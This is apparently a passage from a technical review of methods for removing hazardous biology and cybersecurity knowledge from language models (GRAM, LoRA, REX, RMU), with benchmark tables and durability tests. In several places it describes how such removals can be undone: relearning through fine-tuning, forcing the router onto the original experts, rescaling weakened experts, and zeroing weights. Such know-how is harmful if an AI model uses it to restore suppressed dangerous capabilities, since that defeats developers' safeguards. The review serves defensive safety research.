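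GRAM and LoRA both closely matched filtering on general text, retained domains and removed domains, and resisted relearning about as well. Both used the same training computation as the baseline, while filtering needed five times as much to produce five versions. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect in the relearning test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

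Deleting a module raised the loss mostly on technical terms. In a sentence about herpes, the loss rose on words like "latency" and "viral" and hardly changed on ordinary words. But MaxEnt had the same effect, so this pattern doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or hidden.

Filtering itself didn't remove much here, so matching it is a modest result. In a smaller test with 200 million parameters, the GRAM and LoRA models predicted the removed domains about as well as the baseline did after roughly two-thirds of its training (ratios of 0.69 for GRAM and 0.61 for LoRA). The equivalent figure for medicine in Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model was about 1/7,000. They measured this slightly differently, but that can't explain the gap.

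The labels probably explain part of this. Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source dataset, so an educational web page about viruses counted as general text, and both the filtered model and the GRAM core could learn from it. As with *FlexOlmo*, a developer can therefore switch off what the model learned from a dataset, but not everything it knows about the topic.

### Where LoRA and GRAM differ

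LoRA's success in the main test weakens the argument that dangerous knowledge needs gradient routing. If the labels are complete, LoRA gives a stronger guarantee than GRAM, because its core never trains on the labelled virology. GRAM's core does train on it, and only experiments can show how much that core retains.

In tests on models with 100 million parameters, Roland and colleagues used adapters instead of small MLPs in GRAM, and small MLPs instead of adapters in the fine-tuning method. The results depended on how the added parts were trained and hardly at all on which kind they were. LoRA may also have benefited from the small size of each domain and the model's limited exposure to it, since adapters can run out of capacity when they have to learn more.

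GRAM and LoRA gave clearly different results in two tests. In one, the researchers switched on all four modules or adapters at once. GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, although training had never used several modules together on labelled text. LoRA's scores fell in every domain because its adapters interfered with each other when added together. A developer who wants all 16 combinations would therefore have reason to prefer GRAM. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for the difference.

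The other test used models with 400 million parameters and removed the labels from half of the data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned from all the virology in it. GRAM ran and updated every module on that text. It also got good results only with much smaller modules, each 1.25% of the width of the baseline's MLP.

| With half the labels missing | General text | Removed domains (lower is better) |
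|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | not stated | 0.85 |

Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's lead to absorption, but say this still needs direct investigation. The figures describe the models right after the deletion, before any relearning. The core had always processed unlabelled virology with the virology module switched on, so some of the drop could come from the core's dependence on that module. The labels were also missing at random, as in the Spanish experiment with SGTM.

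Still, the difference between 0.60 and 0.85 is large, and it occurs in the situation a developer is most likely to face. For now, it is the best reason to choose GRAM over LoRA.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To see whether the results depend on model size, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The largest was trained on about 99 billion tokens of general text, and the amount of domain text was always 1% of the amount of general text. They compared GRAM and LoRA with a model trained on data filtered to keep only general text and virology.

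Both methods stayed close to filtering at every size. Ratios on general text remained near 1, and ratios on removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn the basics of language, which they can learn from any text. Larger models learn more domain-specific knowledge, which a model that never saw the domain can't learn from other text. The falling ratios match the trend that Rathi and Radford found for filtering.

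As Roland and colleagues point out in their summary, the ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, so it can fall even though larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more for safety. A model with 500 billion parameters could be far behind its own baseline on virology and still do better on it than a complete model with 5 billion.

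Larger models also seemed to resist relearning better, but the attack on them was smaller relative to their training data. The attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens per domain, which was more than a fifth of the domain text in the smallest model's original training data but only about 0.2% of that in the largest's. O'Brien and colleagues used almost 600 times as much text against their filtered models, so GRAM has not yet been tested against an attack of comparable strength.

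The two largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion parameters, had only one run each, and the virology score at 5 billion was unexpectedly high with the virology module switched on. The likely cause is a change in how the training program adds up gradients from several small batches before each update, which it does because a large batch doesn't fit into memory. Below 5 billion parameters, GRAM's method of adding them up weakened the modules' learning, and the researchers compensated by training the modules on more domain text.

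At 5 billion parameters, they used a better method, which puts a stop-gradient on the parameters of any part that a small batch should not train. But they kept the extra domain text, so the module learned more than they had intended. At 200 million parameters, the same change of method raised the score on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly affected removal (0.70 and 0.69). This supports their explanation and suggests that the anomaly is weak evidence about how well GRAM removes knowledge from large models. The expected score marked on their chart at 5 billion is a guess.

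### What separates GRAM from a deployed model

All the main scores measure how well a model predicts text. That usually tracks ability on real tasks, but Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss something important. Nobody has yet reported testing GRAM on actual questions, but filtering has been tested this way. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and O'Brien and colleagues found the same on one of their biology tests.

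None of the GRAM models had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It could strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. A model without knowledge of a subject might also not learn to refuse dangerous questions about it, though Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. That is encouraging for GRAM, but a filtered model has no modules that later training could disturb.

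As of July 2026, no production model used GRAM. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says it is uncertain whether a production model ever will use the method. GRAM would further complicate training, and developers have other ways to restrict a model that runs on their own servers. Deletion may be more valuable for models with downloadable weights, where those restrictions don't hold. In a statement on such models later that month, Anthropic named modular training as a possible way to make them safer.

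### Models that can learn the knowledge again

In the forum discussion of the announcement by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a commenter asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering, and that both would still help. To get dangerous instructions, a user might have to give the model a huge amount of virology to read. The developer could notice that and step in, and processing all the text would cost the user more than asking a model that already had the knowledge.

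O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and found that models trained on filtered data did well on them when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text, prevented this in ordinary use, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. They note that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the model can find and combine thousands of passages on its own.

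The reply is strongest for models that the developer hosts, because only then can the developer see what the model reads. Someone who downloads the weights can give the model any text without the developer seeing it. There is also a problem if the model stores what it reads in its weights. Once the developer has deleted the virology module, new virology can only go into the core, and it can't be deleted separately later. Keeping it separate would require an empty virology module and the same routing rules for as long as the model keeps learning, as well as labels for at least some of what it reads.

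## Moving knowledge that a trained model already holds

A developer can't use GRAM or SGTM on a model that has finished training, because the model learned about viruses without gradient masking, and masking gradients afterwards doesn't move that knowledge. Suppose ordinary training has left each unit of the two-unit network contributing 1.5 to a target of 3. The error is zero, so routing the example to unit 2 changes neither unit, and deleting unit 2 leaves half of the answer in unit 1.

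Some methods add removable parts to a trained model, but these parts hold only what the model learns afterward. The adapters in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, for example, hold cheating behavior that the model learns in later training. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) froze a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, added 16 private experts to each of two layers, and trained these experts to use software tools. A permission setting outside the prompt controls whether a request can reach them. In 96 test events without valid permission, no private expert ran. With permission, the model's success rate on one tool-use benchmark rose from 50.7% to 72.0%. Huang and Singh don't claim to have removed any knowledge, because the frozen public model may already have similar abilities.

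### How REX works

REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) is meant to move knowledge that a trained model already holds. Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in October 2026 in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. It needs a mixture-of-experts model, and the researchers used three. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2 each have 40 layers with 256 routed experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers with 128 per layer. All three run eight routed experts per token.

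They ran REX separately for biosecurity and cybersecurity on each model, which makes six settings. The hazardous text was a published collection for each subject, and the general text was educational web pages. The method has six steps:

1. Copy the experts that hazardous text uses most distinctively. The program counts how often the router selects each expert on both kinds of text, and copies the eight in each layer with the largest difference. An expert selected for 30% of hazardous tokens and 29% of general ones is just busy. One selected for 12% and 2% probably does something that hazardous text needs in particular.
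2. Weaken the eight originals by multiplying their weights by a number between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength they would compete with their copies for the same tokens, while setting them to zero would badly damage general ability.
3. Let hazardous text update only the copies and the router, and general text only the original experts and the router. Everything else, including the attention layers, stays frozen.
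4. On general text, set the copies' scores to minus infinity before the router makes its top-k choice. The original experts then have to process general text without the copies.
5. Train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and general tokens elsewhere.
6. Remove the copies, then clean up the remaining model with RMU, applied to the experts in three early layers.

Step 5 is necessary because step 4 depends on labels, which nobody supplies when the finished model is in use. It adds two losses. The first pushes the copies' average share of the gate weight toward at least 65% or 75%, depending on the model, on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The second keeps the copies out of the top k on general text. Suppose k is 2, three original experts score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the best copy scores 1.0. With the mask, the layer runs the originals that scored 1.2 and 0.9, but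 the copy would take second place if the mask were removed. The loss pushes the copy's score down until it is at least 0.1 below that of the second-best original.

On the biology text, the copies' share of the gate weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity, where the researchers had far less hazardous text, the share reached only 35–47%. On general text, the copies' share was also higher than intended, up to 20% on Intern-S2.

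The original experts are supposed to forget their hazardous knowledge because they get no more training on hazardous text, while general text keeps changing their weights. In four of the six settings, including biology on Qwen3.5, the copies had a learning rate of zero, so hazardous text trained only the router. All the hazardous knowledge in those copies therefore came from the originals. In these settings, REX duplicates the knowledge and relocates it only to the extent that the originals then forget it.

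For biology on Qwen3.5, the whole procedure took 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text, which is very little for a model of this size. The developer can also keep the copies and reattach them for authorised users.

### Results on WMDP

The test of hazardous knowledge was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced along with the first version of RMU. Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing questions about the most dangerous details would help attackers. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it may not be able to combine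 the facts into a working plan.

*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports that the test has about 1,270 biology questions and 1,990 cybersecurity questions, so chance alone can shift a score by a point or two. The table gives accuracy after the cleanup, both with the copies attached and with them removed.

| WMDP accuracy | Original model | Copies attached | Copies removed | Effect of removal on MMLU |
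|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | −2.9 points |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | −1.4 points |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | −3.9 points |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | −0.7 points |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | −0.3 points |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | −0.6 points |

In every setting, the model without the copies scored within nine points of guessing. The last column understates the loss of general knowledge, because both models it compares had been through REX. The model without the biology copies scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original Qwen3.5 (77.2% versus 82.4%). Removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 also lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, though later fine-tuning raised it to 69.9%.

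The losses on MMLU are very uneven. When REX removes hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects account for 57–75% of the drop, though they supply only 15% of the questions. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on these subjects, but only from 81.7% to 79.0% on all others. When REX removes cybersecurity knowledge, Qwen3.5 falls from 81.8% to 58.5% on the four computer science subjects, which are only 3% of the test and so barely affect the average. A hospital or a software company would notice losses this large. One would expect the biology losses if the same experts hold both hazardous and ordinary biology.

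To check whether deleting any eight experts per layer would have the same effect, the researchers deleted random original experts from Intern-S2 as it was before the biology cleanup. WMDP accuracy averaged 78.9% over five random selections, down from 79.4%. Deleting the copies lowered it to 64.3%, with almost the same MMLU score, so the copies matter far more to hazardous biology than typical experts do.

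But random experts are an easy comparison, because eight out of 256 would usually carry little of the gate weight on hazardous text, while the copies carried most of it. Deleting the eight source experts from the original model would have been a harder test, because it would show how much the training adds beyond finding the right experts.

### What removal does and what cleanup does

The large drops in the results table depend on two operations, and the researchers also report each one separately. For the cleanup-only row, they applied the same RMU settings to the original model without deleting anything.

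| WMDP biology accuracy | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies removed, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cleanup alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Copies removed, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

Without the cleanup, the models would have scored 30.5–36.6 points higher on biology. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, removing the copies alone left about two-thirds of the original performance on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and more than four-fifths on Gemma 4. So most of the knowledge that WMDP tests was still usable without the copies. One possible reason is that the general text, which includes educational web pages with a good deal of biology, preserved some of that knowledge in the original experts.

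RMU alone also came within 3.7 points of the full method on Intern-S2, and it did much less damage to neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on the biology and health questions was 85.8% after RMU alone and 68.2% after removal and cleanup. The researchers think this shows that RMU only suppresses answers to the benchmark, while removal also takes out the surrounding knowledge. But the lower accuracy is a drawback for a developer who wants the model to keep ordinary medical knowledge, and removal is worthwhile for them only if its effect lasts longer.

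The 48.4-point gap on Qwen3.5 is also hard to interpret. Before the cleanup, removing the copies lowered biology accuracy by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. The researchers reattached the same copies, unchanged, after the cleanup, so new knowledge in the copies can't explain the other 29.5 points.

There are two plausible explanations. The copies may hold knowledge that the original experts also held, so losing them mattered less while the originals still worked. Or the copies may let hazardous tokens bypass the experts that RMU damaged. RMU changed only three early layers, and with the copies attached, most of the gate weight in those layers goes to experts that RMU did not change. The later layers then get usable input again and can contribute whatever knowledge they still hold. Reattaching the copies in those three layers alone would show how much of the gap comes from this second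 effect.

Knowledge may also remain in the source experts. Multiplying their weights by 0.5 weakens them but loses no information, and someone who downloads the model could try to identify these experts and scale them back up. The router has also changed, and may no longer send hazardous tokens to the experts that hold the most relevant knowledge.

*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in ordinary unlearning on mixture-of-experts models. Changing the router raises the loss on hazardous text more easily than erasing what the experts know, because one small matrix determines which experts run in each layer. Training therefore tends to send hazardous queries to other experts and leave the knowledge in place. An attacker who has the weights can override the router and force the original experts to run. Restricting how unlearning could change the router reduced the share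 of knowledge this attack recovered from 11% to 3%.

REX keeps the router frozen during its RMU cleanup, which rules out the shortcut at that stage. During relocation, however, it trains the router to prefer the copies, using a learning rate 40 to 60 times that of the original experts on Qwen3.5 biology. Low accuracy after the removal could therefore be partly due to hazardous tokens no longer reaching the right original experts. An attack that forces those experts to run would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

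### Which parts of the relocation matter

For biology on Intern-S2, the researchers also left out parts of the relocation and measured accuracy before any cleanup.

| WMDP biology accuracy, Intern-S2 | Copies attached | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Full relocation | 79.4% | 64.3% |
| Copies allowed to run on general text | 80.7% | 65.9% |
| No routing losses | 84.0% | 70.2% |
| Gradient masks only | 84.2% | 68.4% |

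Adding only gradient masks, as in SGTM, to the copying and weakening that all four variants share produces most of the drop from the original 83.4%. The full method ends 4.1 points lower because its score had already fallen further before the copies were removed. Removing them lowers the score by 15.8 points in the gradient-mask variant and 15.1 in the full method, so the full method's extra parts don't concentrate more of the measured knowledge in the copies.

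Keeping the copies out of general text seems to help only when combined with the routing losses. Adding it to the gradient masks alone made the result slightly worse, while adding it to a version with routing losses improved the result by 1.6 points, which is close to the noise in the test. Each variant was run only once. None of them changes how the method chooses the experts or how much it weakens them, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from those two choices.

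### Fine-tuning before release

The main argument for REX over unlearning is that REX's effect should survive further training. The effect of ordinary unlearning often doesn't, even when the new text is unrelated to the removed topic. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used RMU to lower a Llama model's WMDP biology accuracy from 71.0% to 10.8%. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on general web text, the model scored 72.0%. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia's biology articles, 100 steps were usually enough to restore the original accuracy. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites work in which ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities RMU had suppressed. None of the methods in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) withstood fine-tuning either, and plain Wikipedia text was enough to undo RMU.

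The Shanghai researchers fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, with the life-science subsets removed. They did the same to models treated with nine unlearning methods, although some of these methods had already damaged the models too much for a useful comparison. The table shows biology accuracy before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model that went through fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
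|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, tuned as a competing method | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX, copies attached and removed afterwards | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |
| REX, copies removed beforehand | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |

The second row shows the paper's main result. REX had the lowest accuracy after fine-tuning in all six settings, including cybersecurity. Its protection is still incomplete, since the Intern-S2 model regained almost half of the biology accuracy it had lost.

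REX had an advantage over the other methods in this comparison because the researchers fine-tuned it with its copies attached and removed them only at the end. The copies probably help in two ways. The router sends text related to the hazardous topic mostly to them, so much of what the model learns from that text disappears when the developer removes them. They also keep the error on such text small, so fine-tuning does little to repair the weights that RMU corrupted. The unlearned models had no removable part, so fine-tuning repaired weights that stayed in the model.

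This helps developers, who normally turn a base model into an assistant before releasing it. REX lets them do that training first and remove the copies last. The second row of the table measures this case well.

### Fine-tuning after release

An outsider who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so any fine-tuning they do acts directly on the remaining weights, as it does for the unlearned models. The second row therefore doesn't show how the released model would respond to fine-tuning, although one reason the paper gives for the test is that people routinely fine-tune open-weight models.

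The third row, from one of the paper's ablations, is much closer to the outsider's situation. The researchers removed the copies, applied the cleanup and then fine-tuned the remaining model directly. This recovered between 49% and 65% of the lost biology accuracy, even though the training text was harmless. On Qwen3.5, accuracy rose to 63.0%, about 20 points higher than with the copies attached.

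After fine-tuning, accuracy on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 was within 0.3 points of its level after the removal but before the RMU cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). Fine-tuning most likely undid almost all of the cleanup and left the effect of the removal in place. Some of the cleanup survived on Gemma 4, where accuracy ended at 55.7%, compared with 70.2% before the cleanup.

Removal seems to add some durability. After fine-tuning, all three models that had received the same cleanup without any removal scored higher than their counterparts with removal, by about 16 points on biology and 1.9 to 8.8 points on cybersecurity. On Gemma 4, however, the directly fine-tuned REX model scored 35.7% on cybersecurity, no better than the two best unlearning methods (35.5% and 35.7%). REX's lead over the other methods is therefore smaller, but still present, when all the models are fine-tuned under the same conditions.

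The ablation also doesn't test a deliberate attack. It starts from the cleaned base model rather than the final public one, and includes no fine-tuning on hazardous text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls relearning the most practically relevant threat to models with downloadable weights. An attacker would choose virology papers over harmless instructions, and would probably recover the knowledge faster. The text in REX's ablation was similar in amount to what O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models, but it wasn't chosen to restore the knowledge.

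It would also be hard to know how much relearning to accept, because every version of Qwen3.5 has seen the hazardous text. For comparison, researchers could train a smaller mixture-of-experts model twice, once on filtered data and once on the full dataset, and then apply REX to the second model. They could give both models the same virology papers and record how quickly each learned.

Such a test should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), fine-tuning after RMU raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%, but the model's written answers stayed poor, and many simply repeated one token. Zeroing the RMU-corrupted weights before fine-tuning produced much better written answers, with a quality score of 4.84, compared with 2.24 without zeroing and 5.92 for the original model. Multiple-choice accuracy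 was lower, at 40.3%. A rebound on WMDP can therefore overstate what an attacker has gained, and a low score doesn't rule out that a different attack would recover more. The REX cleanup changes experts in only three layers, so the zeroing attack would be easy to try on it.

Distillation is another way to remove knowledge from a finished model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a new network that starts from random weights learns to imitate a model that has undergone unlearning. The new network learns the behaviour but doesn't inherit the weights in which suppressed knowledge may survive. In tests on Korean and on arithmetic, the new network relearned the removed ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did. A developer could distil a REX model this way, but would then have to pay to train another large network, an expense REX was meant to avoid.
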